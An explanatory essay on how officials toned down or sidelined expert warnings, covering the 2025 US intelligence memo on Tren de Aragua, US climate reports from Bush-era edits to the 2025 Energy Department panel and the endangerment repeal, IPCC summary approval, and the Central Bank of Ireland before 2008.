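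The council had already answered Miller's question in an assessment dated 26 February, which found that Venezuela's government did not control the gang. The Act does not require a president to consult the agencies, so the finding could not stop a deportation by itself, but lawyers could use it as evidence. In the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), filed that June, lawyers for Venezuelans facing deportation asked a federal appeals court to consider the council's later memo. They complained that the government had relied heavily on an FBI assessment without submitting the other agencies' contrary view. If so, the government had cited evidence selectively to the judges. The government opposed the motion.

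### The memo of 7 April

The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025), the second version of the assessment and the one that became public, describes Tren de Aragua as a loose collection of small criminal cells. Some criminals used the gang's name without a direct tie to its leaders. The council thought it highly unlikely that such a group coordinated large-scale migrant smuggling.

The council's main judgement was that Nicolás Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its movement to the United States or its operations there. The council gave three reasons, quoted in the Miami Herald: Venezuelan police had treated the gang as a threat, the government both cooperated and clashed with armed groups instead of commanding them, and the gang's scattered structure would make it hard to command. The council allowed that Venezuela's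 leaders probably sometimes tolerated the gang, and that some officials might work with it for money.

Directive 203 defines "probably" as a 55 to 80% chance. Taken literally, the council's wording left a 20 to 45% chance that a policy of cooperation existed. It is unclear whether "probably" also applied to the statement about directing the gang. Trump could have acknowledged the assessment and said he was acting on the remaining doubt, although that would have been a weaker argument in court.

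The FBI agreed with the main judgement but dissented in part, because its analysts believed that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies in the United States and four South American countries. Much of the evidence came from interviews with detained migrants. The other agencies discounted these interviews because the detainees had reasons to say something incriminating. The council explained over half a page how analysts had weighed these sources, and listed signs that would change their minds, such as weapons transfers.

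Critics on the right thought the council had been too generous to Maduro. The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* complained that the memo left out the long history of ties between Venezuela's rulers and organised crime. That history is relevant, but the council did discuss cooperation, and a government can tolerate criminals at home without sending them abroad.

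### The request to "rethink"

On 20 March, *The New York Times* reported that the February assessment contradicted Trump. The Justice Department opened a criminal leak investigation the next day. On 24 March Joe Kent, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, emailed Michael Collins, the council's acting chair, and told him to "rethink" the assessment. Kent wanted a new version reflecting "basic common sense" by the end of the week. He argued that sending migrants and gang members into the United States was the act of a hostile nation, even if Venezuela's government "isn't specifically tasking or enabling" the gang's operations. But Miller had asked whether the government was doing either of those things. Kent was asking analysts to adopt a different definition of hostility, and defining it is a matter for policymakers.

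Kent was blunter in a second email, dated 3 April. Savage, Barnes and Haberman of *The New York Times* reported that he wrote "some rewriting" was needed "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard or the president. A Reuters report carried by the Bermuda Broadcasting Company cited two people who said Kent had also wanted Gabbard "protected" in the rewriting. Gabbard's office called the *Times* story "false and fabricated".

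In *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Emily Harding considers it quite normal for a policymaker to ask analysts to revisit a judgement, and healthy for analysts to do so. Nearly four weeks had passed since the first version, and new interviews with migrants might have justified a fresh look. Dissents like the FBI's are also fairly common, partly because agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves. A request becomes politicisation when it comes with pressure for a particular answer. Harding thinks the second email, if genuine, would have been a "huge red flag", because it tied the text to the political interests of two officials. She concludes that the truth about the motives on both sides is probably somewhere in between.

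The public details support the less innocent interpretation. The published passages of Kent's emails mention no new evidence, and the FBI's dissent cited reporting as of February 2024, a year before the council's first version. However, leaked extracts can omit context, and parts of the memo are still secret.

Whatever Kent intended, the assessment's conclusion did not change, though Reuters reported that the final version had more "context and nuance".

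### Release and dismissals

After *The Washington Post* reported on the second version in April, Gabbard said the leakers had twisted the intelligence to convey the opposite of its findings. She also wrote that her office "fully supports the assessment" that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Declassified intelligence memo contradicts Trump's claims linking gang to Venezuelan government*. Her own council had concluded nearly the opposite, but the public could not yet check what it had written.

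On 5 May, Gabbard's office released a redacted copy of the memo in response to a freedom of information request. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which had made the request, pointed out in *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) that the administration had cited the leak as a reason for scrapping a policy against subpoenaing journalists. The release made it harder to argue that the memo's contents had been too dangerous to print.

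About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Collins, who had served for some 30 years, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump's Venezuela-gang claims* reports that her office called the two "Biden holdovers" who had "politicized intelligence". By the administration's account, career officials hostile to Trump were shaping analysis and leaking it to obstruct him, and removing them made the agencies more neutral. Rovner notes that such things do happen, and somebody did leak this assessment. But a leak is not evidence that the analysis was slanted, and the council had printed the FBI's more favourable view in the memo. Harding found the accusations against the two "extremely difficult to believe".

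Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* reported in June that Gabbard had begun requiring every council paper to be approved by her or one of her deputies, William Ruger. One intelligence official said the extra steps had reduced output "to a trickle". Gabbard's office confirmed introducing a more comprehensive review, and said directors and their deputies normally read reports before publication. A former council member told Axios he had never heard of intervention at that level.

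A reviewer can catch bias as well as introduce it. Based on Pillar's account of slow reviews, one could test for bias by comparing how long welcome and unwelcome drafts waited, but the office that runs the review holds that evidence.

### Joint assessments in 2026

On 3 November 2026, Reuters reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) that the CIA had stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for subjects such as Iran and Russia. One intelligence official said that the CIA had begun co-authoring some assessments again in recent months, and a CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully".

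Banco and Landay trace this split to a feud between the CIA and Gabbard's office, which began when the office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials in August 2025. The Venezuela memo did not directly cause the split, but the split matters for cases like Venezuela. A joint assessment puts the agencies' different views in one document, where a reader can see that the FBI is in a minority. If each agency writes separately, an official can read only the assessment that supports his view. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, compared the result to lily pads from which "everybody can pick their own".

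Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to lawmakers and their staff after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. Preventing leaks can be a legitimate reason for secrecy, but cutting off a whole legislature just after a military operation also keeps warnings from the people responsible for overseeing it. In 2025 the office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats. Those briefings resumed under Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026 after Gabbard resigned in June.

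Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. Two people said the council's output had slowed, but an official in the director's office said it had stayed close to "historic trendlines".

### How the post-Iraq protections performed

The analytic standards and recorded dissent worked as intended. The 2025 memo estimated how likely its main judgement was to be correct, explained a dispute over sources and included the minority view. The public summary of 2002 had obscured or omitted this kind of information. Including it made the memo hard to dismiss as one-sided. Anyone who wanted to soften the memo would also have had to remove reasoning that a dozen or more agencies had already seen.

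But the standards did not bind the people applying the pressure. Curlee points out that a director can also rewrite Directive 203 or use it as a pretext. She cites CIA director John Ratcliffe's decision to retract 19 finished papers on subjects such as white-nationalist violence and contraceptive shortages. The CIA said the papers fell short of its standards of impartiality, and some may have. As with Robert Gates's edits in the 1980s, it is hard for an outsider to tell whether this was quality control or political interference.

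The ombudsman for complaints of politicisation worked in Gabbard's office, so an analyst complaining about Gabbard's chief of staff would have had to go to one of her subordinates. Congress could have investigated, but Republicans controlled both chambers and showed little interest. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could only condemn the emails, which he did in *Senate Intel Vice Chairman on Trump Administration Attempt to Politicize Intelligence* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

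Publication depended on a leak and a 1960s freedom of information law, neither of which came from the Iraq reforms. The 2004 act also did not protect the authors' jobs. It had placed the council under a director whom the president appoints, and Just Security noted that the administration had tightened its control over finished analysis without changing any law.

### Have analysts begun to censor themselves?

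Officials told Axios in June 2025 that they feared analysts would start to keep their heads down. Some evidence suggests this has happened, but most of it is second-hand.

The CIA's ombudsman surveys staff every year. In July 2026 Shane Harris, citing people familiar with the results, reported in *The Atlantic* that the number of staff worried about political influence on the objectivity of analysis had "gone up significantly" since Trump's return. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes the qualification that the survey was voluntary and that nobody outside the agency knows how many of the thousands of eligible staff responded. The agency has not published the results, so the size of the rise is not publicly known.

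An annual survey provides a baseline, but only if the same sort of people reply each year. Suppose 20% of staff are worried in both years, and a fifth of both the worried and the unworried respond in the first. If two fifths of the worried and a fifth of the unworried respond in the second year, measured concern will rise from 20% to 33% although nobody's opinion has changed. Fear of being identified would lower the figure.

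The survey also measured respondents' worry, which does not show that their work changed. Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), which summarises Harris's article, lists the revoked clearances and the president's misrepresentation of intelligence among their concerns. The Venezuela dismissals are therefore only one possible cause of any chilling effect.

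Banco and Landay report more direct testimony from two former officials and one current official, who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts avoided, so nobody can check their account against what the agencies published. The missing assessments on Iran are consistent with the account, but the CIA's withdrawal and Gabbard's cuts of about 40% to her office's staff could also explain them.

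Jim Himes, the Democrat who will chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, says there is "absolutely evidence" of hesitancy among analysts. In a Reuters interview published in the Jerusalem Post as *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, he cited a legally required survey that he said showed the workforce had begun in 2025 to "feel very real political pressure". Himes has seen documents that the public has not, but he also opposes the administration and is preparing to investigate it.

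Such complaints predate the Trump administration. The Intercept (2024) reported on a RAND study in which John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, described "politicization by omission" under Barack Obama, when analysts left out subjects that might displease their superiors. In a 2021-22 survey by ODNI, the director's office, 87% of respondents across the agencies said they were empowered to uphold the principles of Directive 203, and 13% said they were not. Answers to the same question for 2025 and 2026 would be much better evidence than current descriptions of the problem.

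For now, it seems fairly likely that more analysts are afraid than before 2025. There is much less evidence that fear has changed particular assessments, and no public example of a warning that an analyst decided not to write. Such examples would be hard to find even if there were many. Himes says he is trying to declassify more of the agencies' internal reporting on the effects of the firings.

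## US climate assessments, from edited drafts to a handpicked panel

The intelligence council's memo on Venezuela kept its conclusion, but the people who wrote it were punished afterwards. Climate scientists working for the US government have faced different kinds of interference. Between 2001 and 2005, White House officials under George W. Bush rewrote agency reports on climate change before publication. In 2025 the Energy Department under Donald Trump left the scientists' text alone and asked five known critics of mainstream climate science to write a separate report. Both administrations opposed limits on greenhouse gases and faced the same obstacle, the warning that emissions from human activity are heating the planet and will do serious harm.

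### The White House edits

The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that coordinates environmental policy, reviewed drafts of federal climate reports. Its chief of staff, Philip Cooney, was a lawyer who had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, where his last job was leading the climate team. In 2005 Rick Piltz, who had resigned from the government's Climate Change Science Program, gave *The New York Times* drafts with Cooney's handwriting on them. The Center for Public Integrity's *Climate change hide the assessment* records that Cooney soon left and went to work for ExxonMobil.

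Congress later obtained some 27,000 pages of documents. The House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007) counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and a colleague to the 2003 strategic plan for federal climate research. The committee classed 181 of them as exaggerating or emphasising scientific uncertainty and 113 as playing down the human role in warming.

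| Document | Draft | After White House edits |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic plan, October 2002 | Warming "will" affect Arctic land areas | Warming "may" affect them |
| Strategic plan, October 2002 | Simulations "have demonstrated" that the changes are consistent with a significant human contribution | Simulations "have indicated" that the changes are "likely consistent" with one |
| Strategic plan, June 2003 | Abrupt changes could have "severe" impacts | They could have "significant (positive or negative)" impacts |
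| Environment report, April 2003 | Greenhouse gases are accumulating through human activities and raising temperatures | Some activities emit gases that "may affect" the balance of radiation |

Replacing "will" with "may" turns a claim that something is nearly certain into one consistent with any probability above zero, and a reader of the finished plan could not have noticed the edit.

The total of 294, however, is for edits proposed over four rounds of drafting. Dozens of each kind reached the final plan, but not all of them did. The committee gave no figure for edits in the opposite direction. Some of the changes are also defensible individually. Computer simulations seldom demonstrate anything by themselves, so a cautious scientist might also have preferred "indicated".

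The documents about motive are stronger evidence than the count. In April 2003 Cooney sent the vice president's office a memo about a paper by two astronomers, Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, which the American Petroleum Institute had helped pay for. The paper disputed that the 20th century was the warmest of the past thousand years. Cooney called it "a counterbalance" to the National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and wrote that his office had just inserted a reference to it in a report by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He had also removed nine references to the National Assessment, a large federal study of how climate change would affect the United States. Cooney testified that he thought a legal settlement forbade mentioning the study. But a White House science official had told him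 in March 2003 that the plaintiffs had withdrawn the lawsuit without an agreement.

The EPA report was meant to be the first national picture of the environment. Cooney returned its climate section with the note "These changes must be made." EPA staff then set out three options for the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman. She could accept the edits and face "severe criticism" for misrepresenting the science, drop the section, or refuse the changes and risk antagonising the White House. The staff thought only refusing the changes could produce a credible section, though they doubted the EPA and the White House would agree on a text. Whitman dropped the section.

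A year earlier, the EPA had removed climate change from its annual report on air quality after Cooney asked why the subject was there. An EPA official promised talking points marked "IF ASKED" in case anyone noticed. A missing section doesn't mislead anyone about the science or give critics an altered sentence to quote, but it deprives the public of the whole warning. The strategic plan still contained a weakened warning.

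### Who had the final say

The House Oversight Committee adopted its report on a party-line vote, according to the American Institute of Physics (2007). The committee's Republicans replied in *Preliminary Minority Views* (2007) that Cooney had taken part in an ordinary review, in which nearly thirty other agencies also commented. James Mahoney, the director of the Climate Change Science Program, had a doctorate in meteorology. He stated that he had final authority over the content of the program's reports, and he had rejected some of Cooney's proposals. The Republicans also complained that the majority had interviewed none of the people Cooney had supposedly pressured, and had judged edits from 2003 by the science of 2007.

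Cooney said in his defence that he had relied on a June 2001 National Academy of Sciences report, which did contain caveats about natural variability. His selective use of the report weakens that defence, because he sent the EPA its passages on uncertainty but crossed out a direct quotation from it about human activities raising temperatures.

Mahoney's authority was also weaker in practice than the Republicans suggested. In November 2002 he and a colleague told Cooney in writing that they had accepted about 80% of his roughly 110 revisions to another report, an annual one for Congress, and explained their objections to several others. Cooney had added "in the long run" to a sentence about how better climate models could help people studying ecosystems, and the scientists answered that the research was already useful. They also warned that deleting a paragraph on open research questions would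 make the summary less accurate. Mahoney may have had the formal right to refuse these changes, but the final report included Cooney's phrase and omitted the paragraph.

It is harder to say who a government scientist speaks for. In 2006 Thomas Karl, who ran the national climate data centre, drafted testimony for Congress saying that humans were very likely, with more than 95% probability, responsible for many of the recent changes in climate. The White House budget office deleted the sentence and asked whether this was "his personal opinion" or the administration's position. It was reasonable to ask about the source, and months later the IPCC put its confidence in a similar statement at 90%, lower than Karl's figure. The budget office also said it was open to rewording, but the final text gave no probability. Congress had invited Karl as an expert on the data, and officials with a different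 policy could have sent their own witness.

The editing extended to a legal opinion that EPA lawyers were drafting in 2003, which held that the agency had no power to regulate greenhouse gases. The draft quoted the National Academy of Sciences on human responsibility for warming, and the Council on Environmental Quality objected that the quotations were "unnecessary and extremely harmful to the legal case being made". The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's position in April 2007, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

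### The endangerment finding

That decision meant the EPA had to determine scientifically whether greenhouse gases endanger the public. In December 2009 the agency concluded in its endangerment finding that six of them, including carbon dioxide and methane, threaten public health and welfare. The finding obliged the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles under the Clean Air Act, and similar findings support its rules for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

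The finding is a warning with legal force, unlike an intelligence estimate. To stop regulating vehicle emissions, an administration had to either show that the warning was wrong or argue that the law did not require action on it. The EPA made both arguments in its proposed repeal, issued in August 2025.

### Five critics and a deadline

The EPA relied on an Energy Department report for its scientific argument. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen five people to write it: the atmospheric scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. The department called them the Climate Working Group. They began in the spring of 2025 and finished in less than five months. Their 141-page report argued that climate models exaggerate warming, that American records show no long-term increase in most extreme weather, and that official assessments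 neglect carbon dioxide's benefits for plants. The EPA cited it at least 16 times in its proposal.

Wright wrote in his foreword that he had exerted no control over the authors' conclusions. This is probably true, and he had no need to, because all five had published similar views for years. Cooney had to alter sentences one by one and left his handwriting on the drafts, whereas an official who picks the authors can let them write what they believe. Rovner's manipulation-by-appointment works the same way.

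A handpicked panel's conclusion is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a panel would find the case for danger weak 95% of the time if it really is weak, and 90% of the time if it is strong. A reader who starts from even odds and learns that the panel found the case weak should raise the probability that it is weak from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. The panel's arguments might still be good, but a reader would have to check them, because the five experts' agreement adds little evidence.

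Emails disclosed in a lawsuit, and quoted by Waldman (2026) in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*, show how closely the work followed the EPA's needs. In April 2025 Travis Fisher, the department adviser who organised the panel, promised its members more coordination with the EPA, "particularly the legal team drafting the rulemaking", and sent them the relevant passages of the Clean Air Act. Spencer hoped that the report would raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call the 2009 decision into question.

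Spencer later told Waldman that the panel had been told to address science and not policy, that nobody had pressed it for a conclusion, and that its members were "kept in the dark" about how the department would use their work. His email makes the claim about being kept in the dark hard to accept. The other two claims may well be true, and an author can sincerely hold a view while hoping it will be useful. Fisher called the process "apolitical" by design.

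### What other scientists found

Eight scientists inside the Energy Department reviewed the first draft. Waldman reports that one called its treatment of plant growth misleading because it left out the drawbacks of climate change. Another called its criticism of climate models an "unjustified (and at worst a biased) judgement". A third disputed its statement that sea-level rise at American tide gauges is not accelerating. Reviewers also criticised Wright's foreword, and one called it hypocritical for accusing others of blurring science and policy and then declaring that global warming is not the greatest threat facing humanity.

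Fisher told the authors he had a "hunch that most comments will be rejected". McKitrick says the panel went through every comment carefully and revised the draft before its release, and that the time was tight but sufficient. A list of the comments with the authors' answers would show whether the panel considered them carefully. The department did not respond to Waldman's questions.

Outside the government, Dessler and Kopp (2025) brought together more than 85 scientists to answer the panel in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*. They concluded that the panel's main claims were misleading or fundamentally wrong, and that the panel had reached them by cherry-picking evidence, overstating uncertainties and misquoting published research.

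Some scientists whose papers the panel had cited made the same complaint, and two of their charges are easy to check. Zeke Hausfather objected to the use of a 2019 paper he wrote with three colleagues. The panel took a graph from its supplementary material to show that past projections had overestimated the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air. That point may be fair, but the paper tested whether old climate models had predicted temperatures correctly, and its main finding was that most had. Of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once he and his colleagues allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions and other influences on the climate. The models had mostly got the physics right but had sometimes been given the wrong inputs, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader of the panel's report would conclude from the graph.

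The other charge concerns the oceans, which become less alkaline as they absorb carbon dioxide. The panel cited a 2018 paper by Joshua Krissansen-Totton and colleagues to make the reassuring point that ocean life evolved in mildly acidic water. The paper estimates that seawater had a pH of about 6.6 four billion years ago, where 7 is neutral, and that it rose to about 7.9 over the next three and a half billion years. Human emissions have lowered ocean pH by about 0.1 in under two centuries. Krissansen-Totton objected that slow changes over billions of years are no guide to the effects of a fast one. The panel cited the paper accurately, but the finding doesn't bear on whether today's corals and shellfish can adapt in time.

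Both charges seem justified, but they don't show that everything in the panel's report is wrong, and two examples are too few to tell how common the fault was in its 141 pages.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government but are independent of it, did their own review without a request from the administration. They published it in September 2025, in time for the EPA's public comment period, and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and "has stood the test of time", and that the evidence for it had become stronger. An administration can suppress expert warnings by not commissioning an assessment only if no other respected body has the money and standing to do one.

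### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to keep outside groups from steering federal decisions in secret. When an agency sets up an advisory committee with outside members, it must generally file a charter, announce the meetings and open them to the public, and make the committee's records available. The members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, and the official who appoints them must not inappropriately influence their advice.

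The Energy Department followed none of these procedures when it created the panel. Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025. The government argued that the Act did not apply because it exempts groups that meet only to exchange facts or information with officials. In September the department added that the court had nothing left to decide because Wright had disbanded the panel.

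Judge William Young rejected the exemption on 17 September. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote "Climate Science Report" is Not Exempt* (2025) quotes his view that calling the report a mere literature review "borders on sophistry", because its conclusion recommended a new approach to climate policy. In his judgment of 30 January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, he declared that the panel had broken the Act's rules on open meetings, open records, and fair balance and influence.

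The Act requires balance among the members of the committee itself. The department had said instead that the panel would bring balance to the climate debate, on the view that official assessments are one-sided and five dissenters supply the other side.

Young ordered much less than the plaintiffs wanted. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, their requests included an order forbidding both the Energy Department and the EPA to rely on the report. He had refused a preliminary injunction in September, partly because the groups had already been able to comment on the panel's findings and could challenge any later rule based on them. His final judgment did not bar anyone from using the report. He held that the injury was a lack of information, and that the government had repaired it by releasing the panel's records. He also dismissed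 the EPA, which was using the panel's advice, so the case left that agency with no obligations. He found, in the words of the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act.

The department also released the panel's papers late, in January 2026, after public comments on the proposed repeal had closed on 22 September 2025. People who wrote to the EPA about the report could not mention Fisher's emails or the internal reviewers' criticisms, because nobody outside the government had seen them.

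Disclosure could also weaken internal review, because future reviewers may soften their criticism if they expect a court to identify them. A week before the judgment, Young ordered the department to name the employees who had reviewed the draft, reasoning that accountability to the public outweighed their privacy. He had good grounds, but these eight reviewers had told the secretary's panel that it was wrong. Waldman found that their names were still not public in early February.

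### The repeal

The EPA's final rule, published on 18 February 2026, repealed the endangerment finding and every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles, but dropped the argument that the science was too uncertain. According to Harvard's programme, the agency still claimed that the Clean Air Act covers only pollutants with direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

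Opponents of the repeal agree that the EPA at least professed to abandon the panel's work. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to these opponents, quotes their July 2026 court motion as saying that the agency "purported to eschew reliance on that report". So the EPA went ahead with its decision without using the report that the panel had written for the rule.

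It is uncertain how much the Advisory Committee Act contributed. The judgment came less than three weeks before the rule was published, and relying on an unlawfully produced report would have made the rule easy to challenge in court. But the 85 scientists and the National Academies had already made the report embarrassing to cite. The administration also had its own reason to prefer the legal argument, which had been its main one from the start. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act does not cover greenhouse gases, no future president can restore the rules under that Act, however strong the science becomes. A repeal based on scientific uncertainty would have lasted only until the next administration reviewed the evidence.

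The final rule is in one respect more honest than the proposal, because it rests mostly on claims about what the law allows, which judges can assess, and no longer relies on five experts to make a warning look doubtful. But the argument from futility still depends on calculations of how much warming the vehicle rules would prevent. In their motion, the opponents complain that the EPA replaced the panel's work with a new analysis and did not disclose its methods and data while the public could still comment. Menton dismisses this complaint as "beyond trivial". But if the motion is accurate, the EPA replaced the work of a panel that had met in secret with staff calculations that the public saw too late, and the Advisory Committee Act does not apply to an agency's own staff.

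The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). About two dozen states, along with cities, health and environmental groups and some young people, have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* shows that on 5 October the court refused both to suspend the repeal while the case continues and to pause the case so that the EPA could reconsider. The court gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their written arguments, so it is unlikely to rule on the repeal's legality before 2027.

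### Line-by-line approval

Spencer told Waldman that criticising his panel as a tool of government would be hypocritical when governments use the IPCC's reports in exactly that way. Governments do have a great deal of power over the IPCC's reports, but the two cases differ in which parts governments can change.

Several hundred scientists, most of them nominated by governments, write the chapters of an IPCC assessment over several years. Experts and governments comment on successive drafts, and governments then accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies, a record that the Energy Department's panel did not provide.

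The Summary for Policymakers, which far more people read, goes through a different process. The authors draft it, and government delegates meet for about a week to approve it line by line. They decide by consensus, so one determined country can hold up a sentence. The authors sit in the room and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, so governments can shorten the summary or make it vaguer, but they cannot easily make it false. Under one rule, however, the authors may have to adjust the chapters after the meeting to make them consistent with the approved summary. Critics have seen this rule as a way for diplomats to influence the science.

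Governments put up with the tedium because a country that has approved every line can't easily disown the result.

In April 2014, delegates in Berlin edited the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. They removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income group, which some governments feared would count against them in the coming climate negotiations. They also cut about three quarters of the text on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on that subject, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that delegates struck out whatever made any one government uncomfortable, and that one or two countries were sometimes enough to remove an example. He suggested that the "Summary for Policymakers" had become a summary *by* policymakers, but he did not accuse the delegates of bad faith, since they were negotiators doing their jobs.

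The delegates left his chapter unchanged and the IPCC published it in full, so anyone can compare it with the summary and see what the delegates removed.

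## The Central Bank of Ireland before the 2008 crash

In Washington and London, it was mostly politicians and their appointees who softened expert warnings. At the Central Bank of Ireland, which was legally independent of the government, senior managers toned down the bank's own warnings about a property boom that Irish banks had financed largely with money borrowed abroad. When the banks lost access to that money in September 2008, the government guaranteed almost all of their debts. House prices eventually fell by about half.

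*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), a report that the finance minister requested, gives the fullest account. The team read internal minutes and files and conducted about 120 hours of interviews. Its leader, the economist Patrick Honohan, was the bank's governor, but he had taken the job after the crash and so was not investigating his own decisions. He had called Ireland's credit growth "a waving red flag" in 2004, which gave him some reason to judge his predecessors harshly.

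### The models and the stress tests

From 2004 the bank published an annual Financial Stability Report with the Financial Regulator, the sister body that supervised individual lenders. The report's stated purpose was to assess the health of the financial system, and it was also supposed to be the bank's main tool for getting lenders and the government to change course. Each report opened with the governor's conclusions and a summary, followed by a long body of data and analysis. It ended with technical papers signed by individual economists, with a disclaimer that the views were their own.

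The bank's economists estimated in four ways how far house prices stood above a sustainable level.

| Method | Early 2004 | 2005 | Mid-2006 | Mid-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices compared with rents | 55–63% | 64–70% | 67–73% | No update |
| The same, adjusted for interest rates | 6–35% | 11–35% | 14–45% | No update |
| Incomes and interest rates | – | 15% | – | 33% (calculated in April 2008, unpublished) |
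| Supply and demand | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% | No update |

The first method is crude, because low interest rates can justify higher prices. The last has a worse flaw, because it treats the average mortgage size as one of the basic causes of house prices. If reckless lending pushes up prices, the higher prices therefore appear justified. An official who wanted to call the evidence mixed could point to the last method's estimate of zero overvaluation, but the other three methods all showed some. If these percentages are measured against the sustainable price, 33% implies a fall of 25% and 73% a fall of 42%.

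The bank also ran stress tests, which estimate how lenders would fare in a bad recession. In one kind, it gave lenders a scenario and asked them to estimate their own losses. The 2006 scenario included a fall of about 20% in house prices and a rise in unemployment to nearly 10%. No lender reported a loss. But none had a reliable model for predicting losses on Irish loans, and the central bank's staff could not check their answers.

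In the other kind of test, the staff did the calculations themselves. At a private meeting in late 2006, they showed the lenders one set of results, which assumed that just over 5% of loans went bad. If lenders lost half the value of each bad loan, four of the twelve would fall below the legal minimum of capital, the cushion that absorbs losses. If they lost three quarters, nine would fall below it, and those nine held 88% of the system's assets. The published report left these results out. It mostly gave averages, which looked comfortable, and disclosed only that at least one lender would fall short in a milder case. Averages are a poor guide to the system's safety because one failing bank can bring down others.

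### "Soft landing"

In its 2004 report the bank quoted an assessment that house prices had never risen this much without a large fall afterwards. It then explained why the present might be different, and concluded that the banking system would probably stay healthy. In later reports it again listed the risks and then discounted them. In November 2007, when house prices were already falling, the bank wrote that "the central scenario is, therefore, for a soft landing", meaning a gentle slowdown instead of a crash. Honohan and colleagues found no calculation behind this conclusion.

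Even if a soft landing had been the most likely outcome, it would have been a mistake to emphasise it, because lenders also needed to know what they could lose if prices fell. In an example from Honohan and colleagues, a bank lends €70 million at 9% interest against a property that has a 75% chance of being worth €120 million next year and a 25% chance of being worth €50 million. The bank gets back €76.3 million if the boom continues and €50 million if it ends, for an average of about €69.7 million (0.75 × 76.3 + 0.25 × 50). The loan loses money on average although the boom is three times as likely to continue as to end.

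The government and the Financial Regulator then relied on the central bank's reassurance. In November 2006 the government told parliament that commentators expected a soft landing and that the central bank's report shared this view (Oireachtas, 2006). Patrick Neary, who ran the Financial Regulator from 2006, later said that its decisions had followed the central bank's forecasts (The Journal, *Patrick Neary is 'deeply sorry'*). A parliamentary inquiry counted the near-universal acceptance of the soft-landing theory, without any substantial test, among the key failings (Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis, *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin*, 2016).

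### Who toned it down

Many people who worked on the reports told Honohan and colleagues that senior managers wanted to avoid alarm. The managers feared that newspapers would describe the bank as "bearish" about property. They let the staff know this, which discouraged economists in a hierarchical institution from offering a gloomier assessment. The minutes of the reports' steering committee support this account. They record a 2006 decision to omit from the main text an estimate that houses were 15% overvalued, although the estimate stayed in a research paper.

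Honohan's team did not say which managers were responsible. Two retired officials went further at the parliamentary inquiry in 2015. Browne (2015), in *Clarification Statement of Frank Browne*, says that his group, which monitored financial stability, rated the housing market red on a traffic-light scale. In 2005 the deputy director general told him that senior management had already decided to change the rating to amber. Browne also says that managers rejected two of his papers, one on the danger that banks would run short of cash, and that he learned only later that somebody had deleted the results of two house-price studies from the 2007 report.

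In *Clarification Statement of Thomas O'Connell*, O'Connell (2015), the chief economist, says that Liam Barron, the director general, decided to leave the overvaluation estimates out of the 2007 report, "presumably" for fear that publishing them would burst the bubble. Barron left his post in August 2007, three months before the report came out, so either he made the decision early in the drafting or O'Connell is wrong about who made it. Barron had also not seen this accusation when he gave the inquiry his own statement, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank cut property bubble warning from report*. The Irish Times' *John Hurley unaware of 'contrarian views' in Central Bank* reports that Hurley, the governor at the time, denied knowing of any "contrarian views" inside the bank.

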